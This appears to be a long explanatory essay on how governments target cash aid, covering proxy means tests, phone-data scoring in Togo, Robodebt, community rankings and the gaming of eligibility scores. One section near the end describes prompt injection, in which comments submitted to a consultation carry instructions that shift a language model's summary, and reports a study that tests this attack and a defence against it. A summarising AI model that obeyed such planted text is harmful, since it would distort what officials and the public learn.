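To decide which households are poor enough to receive cash payments, governments in rich countries check people's incomes against tax and payroll records. In poorer countries, many people farm or work informally, and nobody records what they earn. Governments there often rely on a proxy means test, which estimates how well off a household is from things that are easier to observe, such as its roof. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

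Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, describe how Indonesia's government built one. Statisticians took existing surveys that recorded what households consumed along with facts about their homes and members. They chose 49 of these facts, including the type of wall, whether the family had a motorbike, and the education of the head of the household. Then they fitted a regression, which gives each fact a weight:

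predicted consumption = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₉*x*₄₉

Each *x* is a fact about the household, and the *b*s are the weights that bring the predictions closest to the consumption recorded in the surveys. Officials then went door to door collecting the 49 facts, a computer calculated the scores, and the lowest-scoring households received the money, up to a number of households set in advance.

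On average, the formulas accounted for 48% of the variation in consumption. Much of the rest comes from circumstances that possessions do not reveal. A family whose earner is too ill to work may go hungry in a large house, and the test will still class them as comfortable. People also hide possessions. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research which found that, after a census included a question about flat-screen televisions, households under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey.

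### From roofs to phone records

When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Togo had no register of household wealth and no time to compile one. Its emergency cash programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, whom officials identified by the occupations listed on the voter register. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, and *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped it do so.

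The researchers began with other researchers' estimates of wealth, made from satellite images, for each square of land 2.4 kilometres across. Averaging these by canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, gave the government the 100 poorest of its 397 cantons. To rank the people living there, the researchers needed a sample of people with both phone records and a known poverty score, so they interviewed 8,915 phone subscribers and gave each a proxy means score. They then calculated features of each subscriber's phone use from the phone companies' records, such as how often the person called and from how many places. A machine-learning program found the combinations of features that best predicted the scores and used them to predict scores for the other subscribers. The cut-off was set at 29%, the share of people in those cantons that the budget covered.

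A cut-off can produce two kinds of mistake. An exclusion error leaves out somebody who is poor, and an inclusion error pays somebody who is not. Here are the rates from rural Togo applied to 1,000 people, of whom 290 are poor:

| | Poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 136 | 154 (inclusion errors) | 290 |
| Not paid | 154 (exclusion errors) | 556 | 710 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

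The exclusion error rate is 154 out of 290, or 53%. The inclusion error rate is 22% if it means the share of better-off people who were paid, but 53% if it means the share of payments that went to better-off people. Researchers use both definitions, so the same programme can look careful or wasteful. The scores put 692 of the 1,000 people in the right group, an accuracy of 69%, which is only 10 percentage points higher than the 59% that drawing lots would achieve.

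Aiken and colleagues compared the phone scores with other methods, both for the rural programme and in a simulation of a national one. These are the shares of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed:

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
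| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Workers in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

In the countryside, the phone scores beat everything else the government could have used in 2020. Nationally, a rule that paid farm workers did slightly better than the scores. A freshly calibrated proxy means test would have done much better still, but Togo had no household register to run one on.

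In the rural column, "poor" means a low score on a proxy means test, because the phone interviews were too short to measure consumption. That test captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption, so the model was predicting an estimate of consumption. The national column is more reliable because interviewers measured consumption in person, though it covers only households whose phone numbers matched the companies' records.

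Many people dropped out before the scores could affect them. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If trying to register, succeeding, and being selected by the score were independent, only about one poor person in seven would have got through all three steps (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). Applicants also needed a phone, which 71% of men in rural areas had, compared with 33% of women. Aiken and colleagues found that the scores did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could test this only among households with phone records. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a study in Afghanistan raised the same concern about missing households without phones.

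### What later studies found

More recent research has confirmed that phone scores are cheap and usually the second-best method. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared them with a proxy means test and with rankings by neighbours in southern Bangladesh, where a charity was giving $300 each to 22,000 households. The proxy means test was the most accurate. Slides on the same research by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues suggest that the test found 50% of roughly the poorest fifth of households and the phone scores found 32%. Drawing lots would have found 21%. (The slide reverses the labels for the test and the phone scores, probably by mistake, since that contradicts the study's own ranking.)

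A proxy means test costs more than a phone score because somebody has to visit every household. Blumenstock and colleagues put the cost of a visit at $1.25 in Bangladesh and about $4 in a typical programme, while scoring one more phone costs almost nothing. The Bangladeshi programme had about $50 for each household it screened, so $1.25 was a small price for finding more of the poor. If the budget had been $3 per household, the visits would have taken two fifths of it. The researchers estimate that proxy means tests would do more good in 66 of 95 countries and phone scores in 10. In the other 19, the better method depends on the cost of a visit.

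*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates what Togo would have to spend to reduce its poverty rate to 1%. Basing payments on satellite images alone would cost 24% less than paying everyone the same amount, but 18% more than basing them on household surveys.

These comparisons depend on how poverty is measured. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) used phone and satellite data from 2013 to rank 13,985 small divisions of Sri Lanka. Their model found 83% of the poorest quarter, compared with 45% for a map of night-time lights. But they measured poverty with an index of household assets from the census. When they grouped the divisions into 331 larger areas and checked the index against an official estimate of consumption, the index picked out only 17 of the 25 poorest areas. A ministry that wanted to relieve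 low consumption could therefore target many of the wrong places, even with a map that predicted the asset index very accurately.

The asset index also limited what the model could learn. All 1,925 divisions that it labelled as poor were rural, so the model had no example of a poor city neighbourhood. The model also did badly in places unlike those it had learned from. When the researchers tested it on a province after training it on the other eight, it found 94% of the poorest quarter of divisions in the prosperous Western Province but 46% in the Northern Province, where there had been a civil war. Errors were about 11% larger in the divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in those that differed least. The overall link between difference and error was weak, and the divisions that differed most include rich pockets as well as poor ones, but a poor estate in a comfortable district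 is an obvious concern.

Models and the data they use also go out of date. In Togo, when either the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the phone method lost nearly all the accuracy it had gained over choosing people by where they lived.

### Why predictions crowd towards the average

Even with fresh and accurate data, a model of this kind tends to make the poorest people look less poor than they are. Suppose 100 households use their phones in the same way, and 90 of them live on $3 a day per person while ten live on $1. A model that has only the phone records must give all of them the same figure. Standard training penalises the square of each error, and the figure with the lowest total penalty is the average, $2.80, which is nearly three times what the ten poorest households live on.

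Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe this shrinkage with a straight line:

predicted wealth = *k* × true wealth + *m* + random error

Here *k* is between 0 and 1, and *m* is a constant. The smaller *k* is, the more the predictions bunch together. In an ordinary regression, *k* equals the share of variation that the model explains, at least on the data used to fit it. If the model explains 48%, as in Indonesia, a household that consumes $1 less than average will typically be predicted to consume only 48 cents less.

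Pettersson and colleagues tested a satellite model on African survey data and found that it overstated wealth in poor places and understated it in rich ones. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found that satellite-based maps make rural areas look too rich and cities too poor. In most of the countries it studied, adding random noise to the true figures also ranked rural places as wealthier than they were, so much of the bias probably comes from imprecision rather than from satellite images in particular.

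If a model shrinks everybody's figure in the same proportion, their order stays the same and a fixed quota reaches the same people. Shrinkage causes errors when officials compare the predictions with a fixed poverty line, because too few of the poorest will fall below it, or when they pay more to people in deeper poverty. It also understates the effect of aid. If *k* is 0.6 and a programme raises a village's wealth by ten points, the predictions will rise by only six.

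Officials can estimate *k* and *m* from places where they know the true figures, then subtract *m* from each prediction and divide by *k*. This corrects averages over many villages, but it also magnifies random errors, so it is a poor way to decide which family to pay. No formula can pick out the ten poorest households in the example, because their phone records look like everyone else's. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) proposes accounting for uncertainty when setting payments, so two households with the same estimated income may receive different amounts if one estimate is less reliable.

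### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an extreme case of averaging, though it used no machine learning. The country's welfare agency wanted to recover overpayments from people on benefits, who had to report their earnings every fortnight. From the mid-2010s, software compared these reports with annual incomes from the tax office. If nobody supplied the actual fortnightly earnings, the software spread the income evenly over the period it covered and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

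Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns her $1,000 in earnings for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. In the straight line above, *k* is zero and *m* is $1,000.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. She was entitled to the full $600 for 13 fortnights, or $7,800. Somebody earning $1,000 a fortnight would have been entitled to only $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 over the same period. The agency would therefore demand that she repay the $5,200 difference, although she owed nothing.

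The tax office's figure and her own reports were both correct. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount all year. Its errors therefore fell on people with irregular work or a spell of unemployment, who are especially likely to need a benefit. They could dispute the result, but often had to find payslips that were years old.

The government conceded in 2019 that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The agency had treated a mismatch between the averaged figure and a recipient's reports as proof of a debt, when it was a fair reason to ask for payslips.

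### Who villagers thought was poor

The woman's neighbours would have known that she was out of work. Alatas and colleagues ran an experiment with the Indonesian government to test how well neighbours can identify the poor, in 640 neighbourhoods averaging 54 households each. Households identified as poor would receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. In a third of the neighbourhoods, chosen at random, officials used the proxy means test. In another third, residents met and ranked every household. A facilitator hung a string across the room to represent the range from poorest to best off, and residents told him where to place a card for each family. The remaining neighbourhoods combined the two methods.

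The researchers had measured each household's consumption beforehand and used a poverty line of about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices. By that standard, the proxy means test misclassified 30% of households and the residents misclassified 33%. The residents' extra mistakes were mostly about people near the line, and they identified the very poorest about as well as the test did. In a simulation of monthly payments like those in Indonesia's main cash programme, choosing recipients by the test reduced the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5%, and letting residents choose reduced it to 32.0%. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

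Residents were much happier with their own lists, which drew 60% fewer complaints than the test did. This mattered to the government because more than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in its national programme after protests over who was on the list.

Among the neighbourhoods that held meetings, the error rate was no higher in the half where only local leaders attended, despite the worry that they would favour their friends. Leaders' relatives were less likely to be chosen at meetings than by the test, whatever their income. Tiredness was a bigger problem, because residents outperformed the test at the start of a meeting but their rankings got worse as it went on.

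Most of the disagreement arose because residents defined poverty differently. They knew things about their neighbours' consumption that the test missed, but they also gave weight to whether a family could earn. If two households consumed the same amount and one was headed by a widow, they tended to rank hers as poorer.

*Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when much more was at stake. In one programme, selected families received nearly $1,000 over six years. In another, villages chose more than 8 million households for COVID-19 payments. Villagers again favoured poorer households, though their choices matched poverty slightly less closely than an up-to-date proxy means test would have. They also gave extra weight to widowhood and recent illness. But in Bangladesh, neighbours' rankings were the least accurate of the three methods and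 still the most popular, so a method's popularity is not good evidence that it finds people in need.

Whether the test or the residents did better at finding the right people depends on what the payment was for. Indonesia's government defined poverty as low consumption, and the test was a little better at finding that. But consumption was also a proxy. Governments want people to be fed, housed and safe from ruin, and a widow who keeps up her spending this month by selling her goats is closer to ruin than her level of spending would indicate. If the payment was meant to protect people from hardship, the residents were probably better at identifying who needed it.

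But they could not compare their own neighbourhood with the next one. Alatas and colleagues had to fix the number of recipients in each place beforehand. The researchers calculate that the test would have been six percentage points better, instead of three, if its scores had also been used to divide the money between places. This suggests using a common measure to share out money across a country and local knowledge to choose people within each village.

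A government can also keep the test and change what it predicts. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) proposes choosing weights that predict residents' rankings in a sample of communities, rather than consumption. Other villages would then get scores based on a local idea of poverty without holding meetings, where people may be ashamed to be named as poor. A recent illness would still not affect a household's score unless the form asked about it.

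### When workers can overrule the score

In West Virginia, a contractor's algorithm helped to set the care budget of a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities. Katyal (2022) recounts in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that her funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home, and that the contractor did not disclose which factors went into the calculation. A worker free to depart from the score in her case might have noticed what the cut would do to her.

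The best-known evidence on discretion comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. When somebody calls the county's child-welfare hotline, workers decide whether to investigate the family. Since 2016, a computer model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. Removal is an awkward proxy for harm because the county itself decides on removals. Katyal adds that people report Black families more often over minor matters, such as a missed doctor's appointment, so they are likely to be overrepresented in the data. The county did consult residents about the tool, but Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that official records of such consultations filter out opposition to having a score at all.

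*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of the county's decisions and drew on interviews with the workers. If the county had followed the score alone, the researchers calculate, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for what they knew the model got wrong. The main result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county.

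County officials reasonably called the comparison hypothetical, since the score has never made decisions on its own. All the workers in the study could see the score, so the result does not show how large the gap would have been without it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped develop the tool, found that racial gaps in removals narrowed after the county introduced it. Both findings can be true, because a score may restrain some workers' prejudices while other workers correct the score.

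A smaller gap could mean that workers spared Black families needless investigations, but it could also mean that they overlooked some children in danger. Checking the decisions against later removals cannot fully settle which happened, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a more direct reason to trust the workers. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The study found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them which ones were. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had said. In Togo, people registered, qualified and were paid without meeting an official, so nobody was in a position to notice when a score made no sense.

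## How do people and organisations exploit the measures?

Once a score decides who gets money, some people will try to change it, as householders did under the window tax and landlords did in the boiler example. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the general point in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it to control something. The familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, came later. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more officials rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity they wanted to monitor.

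Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes less informative when it is used as a target, and Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured is also harmed. The window tax had both effects. Owners bricked up their windows, which made the window count a worse guide to wealth and left their tenants living in dark rooms.

Officials usually choose a measure because it has risen and fallen with the thing they care about, but they saw that link when nobody gained by changing the measure. When money depends on it, people look for the easiest way to change it. Under a window tax, for example, bricking up a window is easier than moving to a smaller house. Sometimes the easiest way is also the one officials want. An exam can lead a student to learn the subject, and a payment for vaccinating a child gets the child vaccinated.

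People can also change what they report without changing how they live. After a census in Indonesia asked about flat-screen televisions, households under-reported them, but Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues found no fall in sales.

### Who gains from manipulation

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) uses a simple model of strategic response. Suppose a programme scores people's need from one recorded feature, each unit of the feature adds *b* to the score, and each point on the score is worth one unit of money. An applicant who changes the feature by *d* gains *bd*. The change costs (*c*/2)*d*², where *c* reflects how hard the feature is for that person to change. Because *d* is squared, small changes cost little, but each further change costs more than the last.

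The applicant should keep going until a little more change would cost as much as it brings in. The extra gain is always *b* and the extra cost is *cd*, so the best choice is

*d* = *b*/*c*

If *b* is 2 and *c* is 4, the applicant shifts the feature by 0.5. The score rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1, at a cost of (4/2) × 0.5² = 0.5.

Now suppose two people apply for a single grant. Ana's true figure is 3 and Ben's is 2.5, so she needs the money more.

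| | Score with no manipulation | Score if *c* = 4 for both | Score if *c* = 1 for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 9 |

When manipulation is equally hard for both, Ana stays ahead and gets the grant. Each has wasted 0.5, but officials who expected this could subtract a point from everyone and recover the true scores. When Ben can change his record more easily than Ana, he shifts it by 2, his score rises by 4, and he gets the grant, so the score now partly measures how good people are at manipulating it.

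Gaming a measure can occasionally move the neediest applicants up the list, if they find the measured feature easiest to change, perhaps because they have more free time. But the people who can change it most easily are at least as likely to be those with a friend in the office or a relative who understands the form.

The score rises by *b* × *b*/*c*, or *b*²/*c*, so doubling the weight on a feature quadruples the rise. This is awkward for officials because the features that predict need best tend to get the largest weights.

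Many programmes have an eligibility line instead of a sliding payment. If crossing the line is worth *G*, an applicant will cross whenever (*c*/2)*d*² is less than *G*, where *d* is the distance to the line. With *G* at 8 and *c* at 4, anyone less than 2 units from the line will cross it, and nobody has a reason to go further. Officials who plot the scores should therefore see a cluster of people just on the eligible side and a gap just on the other, as with the houses that had nine windows instead of ten.

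### Colombia's poverty line

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover found such a pile in Colombia. From 1994 to 2003 the country ran a Census of the Poor, a proxy means test that scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on their answers about their home, utilities, education and members. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipal officials decided when to hold the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover had records for about 18 million people in urban areas.

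In the early years, local politicians seem to have exploited the interviews themselves. Many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. A family interviewed in an election year might well have been poor.

Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. The spikes in interviews disappeared, and from 1998 scores began to cluster just below the line. An even spread would have put about 1% of people at each score. In 1997 the share of people at each score dropped by only 0.02 percentage points at the line, which could easily be chance, but the drop was 0.87 points in 1998 and reached 1.68 in 2001.

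A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but it doesn't explain the jump at 47 because it would have lowered scores on both sides of that line. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where nobody could gain from a low score, and found no jump at 47. The formula itself doesn't produce one either. They worked through its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the number leading to each score changes smoothly across the line.

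The records suggest that officials did much of the manipulating. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had the same interview date, the same score of 31, and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Their records also listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified around 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same place and month. Of these, 97% fell below the line, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. When they recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so the culprits had usually changed the answers the software used to calculate the score.

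Camacho and Conover also mention stories of families hiding possessions, and borrowing and lending children, to lower their scores. But a family could lower only its own score, whereas an official with the formula could lower thousands. In the model, the official's *c* was close to zero.

Winning votes appears to have been part of the motive. The jump at the line was larger where the previous mayoral race had been close, but only in the six months before an election. The jump was slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers. Those municipalities may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that scrutiny deterred cheating.

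Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores altered, about a third of the number who should have qualified, and put the cost at 7% of the health and social security budget. The harm is harder to estimate. In the 1993 survey, people who scored 47 lived on about 15% of the minimum wage per head, not much more than the 11% for people who scored 25 or less. Some of those whom officials moved below the line must have needed the insurance badly. But the money could have gone to even poorer people, and a mayor looking for votes had little reason to choose the neediest.

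### Paying people to fool an app

Colombian officials changed answers to a questionnaire, but a phone score, like the one used to choose recipients in Togo, is based on behaviour that people can change themselves. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran an experiment in Nairobi to see how people would change it. Lenders in Kenya already used phone data to decide how much to lend, and the researchers built an app that worked in a similar way. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of how the 1,557 participants used their phones, and offered them a new challenge every week.

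In some weeks, participants were paid the same whatever they did, which showed the researchers how people normally behaved. In others, the app rewarded one behaviour, for example by paying 12 Kenyan shillings for each call received, and the researchers measured how far people changed it. This gave them an estimate of *c* for each behaviour. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and someone at the 90th percentile could do so about twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

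In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted that the participant was a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like an intelligent person, or like someone with another characteristic. The researchers randomly chose who would see the payment formula. One example, in the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), pays 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus another 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. People who saw the formula also got a calculator with sliders that showed how changes in their phone use would affect their payment.

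Participants who did not see the formula were poor at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw it. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers also assigned people at random to one of two kinds of formula. A standard method picks the weights that best fit normal behaviour. If *y* is the right payment for a person and *x* is how they normally behave, it minimises the average of

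(*y* − *a* − *bx*)²

The alternative, which the researchers call strategy-robust, allows for the shift that the formula will itself cause. It minimises the average of

(*y* − *a* − *b*(*x* + *b*/*c*))²

A large weight on an easily changed behaviour now carries a penalty, because some people will change that behaviour much more than others, which makes the differences between people harder to detect. In the formula for income, the deduction for each outgoing text fell from 0.395 to 0.107 US cents, while the reward for each outgoing call fell only from 0.625 to 0.542.

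Björkegren and colleagues judged each formula by its typical error, the gap between what it paid people and what it should have paid them:

| | Standard formula | Strategy-robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, nothing to gain | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants could not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants could see the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the formula, accounting for manipulation reduced the error by 51 cents, or 11%. It increased the error by only 8 cents, or about 2%, when nobody manipulated anything, so it is worthwhile for a programme that expects manipulation.

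The experiment is less informative about how well phone scores work. The errors were about as large as the average payment, and phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes. The advantage of the strategy-robust formula was clear only when the researchers pooled all the challenges, and for income alone it could have been chance. The researchers' model also predicted that the standard formula would have an error of $7.78 once people could see it, but the actual error was $4.64. Participants had a week to earn a few dollars, whereas a family that could gain health insurance would try harder and have years to learn.

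Officials could instead refit the formula whenever people adapt to it, as companies often do, but this can fail badly. The researchers simulated a formula with three behaviours, choosing the numbers to show the danger. The standard formula had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Refitting reduced the error to about 1,500, because the new formula ignored the behaviour that people had been faking. People then stopped faking it, so it looked useful again, the next formula gave it a large weight, and the error returned to about 4,200. The formulas were still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds. The strategy-robust formula had an error of about 7 from the start.

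In their slides for *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik recommend giving manipulable data less weight than it seems to deserve. People then manipulate the data less, which makes it more reliable and tempts officials to raise the weight again. If they do, the manipulation returns. A ministry would therefore have to commit to ignoring some information that looks good.

Most ministries cannot run a 1,557-person experiment before setting a benefit formula. Björkegren and colleagues tested a substitute by asking 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's estimates. In simulations, formulas based on these predictions still predicted income substantially better than the standard formula, and intelligence about as well.

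### Fake answers to a consultation

People who want to change a policy rather than their own score can submit extra responses to a consultation. In October 2023, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care ran the consultation mentioned earlier, on smoking and youth vaping, which proposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the responses in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using the department's reports and its answer to a freedom of information request. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the department received 118,756 responses and classed 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots.

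Every response flagged as coming from a bot consisted only of multiple-choice answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). All but two answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those disagreed with the restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number reported hearing about the consultation on social media. A short script could tick three boxes 90,000 times without AI, although newspapers called these AI bots.

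Of the 27,921 remaining responses, 79.6% supported the plans on disposable vapes, according to a councillor's blog post that quotes a report in the *Mirror* (Black, 2026, *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*). The ban went ahead. If the department had counted every response, support would have been at most 19%, and lower if some of the 27,921 did not answer the question.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification, and they do not know who sent the responses. The first gap matters more for the result. The responses counted as genuine came from roughly 22,200 supporters and 5,700 others. If about 16,500 of the flagged responses (18%) had come from real opponents, there would have been no majority for the restrictions. Such a large mistake seems unlikely, given how uniform the responses were, but a real vaper who followed a link from Facebook, ticked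 "disagree" and left would have looked much like a bot.

Even without bots, a consultation is better at collecting reasons than at measuring public opinion. These bots gave no reasons, so software that sorts written answers into themes, such as Consult, would have had nothing from them to count.

Language models remove that protection because they can write thousands of different letters, each giving a plausible reason. Generation Without Tobacco's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) accuses the cigarette company of doing something like this. It cites an investigation by Pointer, a Dutch news outlet, and reports that a large majority of the Dutch parliament condemned the campaign. Generation Without Tobacco campaigns against the tobacco industry, so its account is not neutral.

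Such accusations can also be wrong. An opinion writer in The Critic, a British magazine, disputes that the number of responses to an EU consultation on tobacco and vape taxes, 18,480, was a sign of bots. The taxes would affect tens of millions of people, and 4.6 million had answered an EU consultation on daylight saving time in 2018. This argument is fair, but a small total doesn't prove that the responses were genuine.

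If officials become too suspicious, people with real objections lose out. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on informative market prices. When they suspected manipulation, they used the prices less and chose worse policies, even if nobody had manipulated the market. Consultations may work the same way. A company that floods a consultation with fake letters against a tax might fail to stop the tax but still lead officials to discount genuine letters from shopkeepers later.

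### Text planted for the software

Fake letters work by being numerous, but when a language model writes the summary, one submission may be enough. The model receives both its instructions and the public's comments as text, and it does not always distinguish between them. Somebody can therefore submit a comment containing instructions to the model, and if the model follows them, the summary changes for everyone. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

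Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo, who worked on the Brazilian voting experiment, tested the risk with Clément Contet in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025). They asked two small language models to write statements that a group of people could agree on, and planted text among the opinions the models were given. The planted text could shift the resulting statement, especially when the consensus was ambiguous to begin with, and text criticising the consensus was more effective than text supporting it. The researchers then trained a model to prefer the statements it would have written without the planted text. This helped considerably, but offered only limited protection when the consensus was ambiguous.

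Larger models may be harder to steer than the two in the study. The finding about ambiguity still matters for governments, because they tend to consult people on questions where opinion is divided or unclear. An official who has read twenty letters will notice if a summary opposes a flood wall that nearly everyone wants, but a summary that leans towards one site will not look odd if opinion is split over where to build the wall.

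A count of themes is less exposed to planted text. If the software reads each response separately, text planted in one response might corrupt that response's labels, but it cannot alter the labels on the others. Steps in which a model reads many responses together, such as drafting the list of themes, are more vulnerable.

### Should officials publish the formula?

In the Kenyan experiment, keeping the formula secret largely preserved its accuracy. Participants who could not see the formula mostly guessed wrong, and the standard formula's error was only 12 cents higher than when people behaved normally. Publishing the formula raised the error by a further 86 cents, or 23%. A government that cared only about accuracy over a single week would therefore keep its formula secret.

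Over a longer period, people work out the rules. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's phone-based loan decisions for several months. Once he had worked out the rules, he took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Enforcement can also reveal a rule. In an earlier version of their paper, they mention research on Chilean fish sellers, who learned how inspectors operated as a ban on selling an endangered fish became stricter, and got better at evading the ban.

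Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and formula in 2003, kept the formula secret, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover thought these changes would help, but they also cite a 2008 study that found individuals manipulating the new census. Even when the formula is secret, people can guess that owning a refrigerator will count against them.

Secrecy also changes who can manipulate the score. If the formula is secret, the people with the lowest *c* are the insiders who know it and anyone who can pay them. Publishing it removes the insiders' advantage but makes manipulation easier for everyone, which may increase the total amount of manipulation. In Colombia in 1997, the formula went to the officials who handled the records, who could do the most damage with it.

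People who are scored honestly have the strongest claim to see the formula. The woman in West Virginia who lost much of her care budget, for example, could not tell whether the algorithm had used a wrong fact about her. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Outsiders need the formula too. Camacho and Conover had it, so they could recalculate millions of scores and spot some that no set of answers could produce.

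Better design makes this conflict less severe. Björkegren and colleagues found that, compared with keeping the standard formula secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the strategy-robust formula raised it by 9.3%. Officials can also estimate the increase before publishing. The researchers used data from the weeks that rewarded a single behaviour to predict that disclosing the strategy-robust formula would add 36 cents to the error, and it added 35. For a benefit that people depend on, a 9.3% increase in error seems reasonable in exchange for being able to check and challenge a decision, although the increase could be much larger where more money is at stake.

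Officials could instead publish the list of facts that count and keep the weights vague. This might discourage risk-averse people from gaming the measure, since they could not be sure that a change would help them. A family could still correct a wrong entry, but it could not work out whether the entry had changed the result, so the list would be a poor substitute for the exact weights in an appeal over a large sum.

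Secrecy is easier to defend for the filters that detect fake responses. Nobody's income depends on understanding how the health department spotted bots, and publishing the method would help the next sender avoid detection. But secrecy also meant that Maani and Gilmore had to accept the figure of 90,835 without being able to check it. The department could let an independent statistician examine a random sample of the flagged responses in confidence, along with any technical records it kept of their origin. A few hundred responses would be enough to show whether the share from real people was anywhere near 18%.

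## Can the measure replace the aim inside government itself?

The councillors in the boiler example wanted old people to be safe in winter and never cheated, but within a year they were discussing only boiler replacements. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change value capture and gives it three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings offer an explicit version of those values, usually simplified and often a number. Third, they adopt that version unchanged, and it dominates their decisions. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes his shorter account, in which "the simplified version takes over".

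Value capture differs from Goodhart's law in that it can happen even if the measure stays accurate. Even if the register had held the right date for every boiler, the councillors could still have forgotten the widower who cannot pay for gas.

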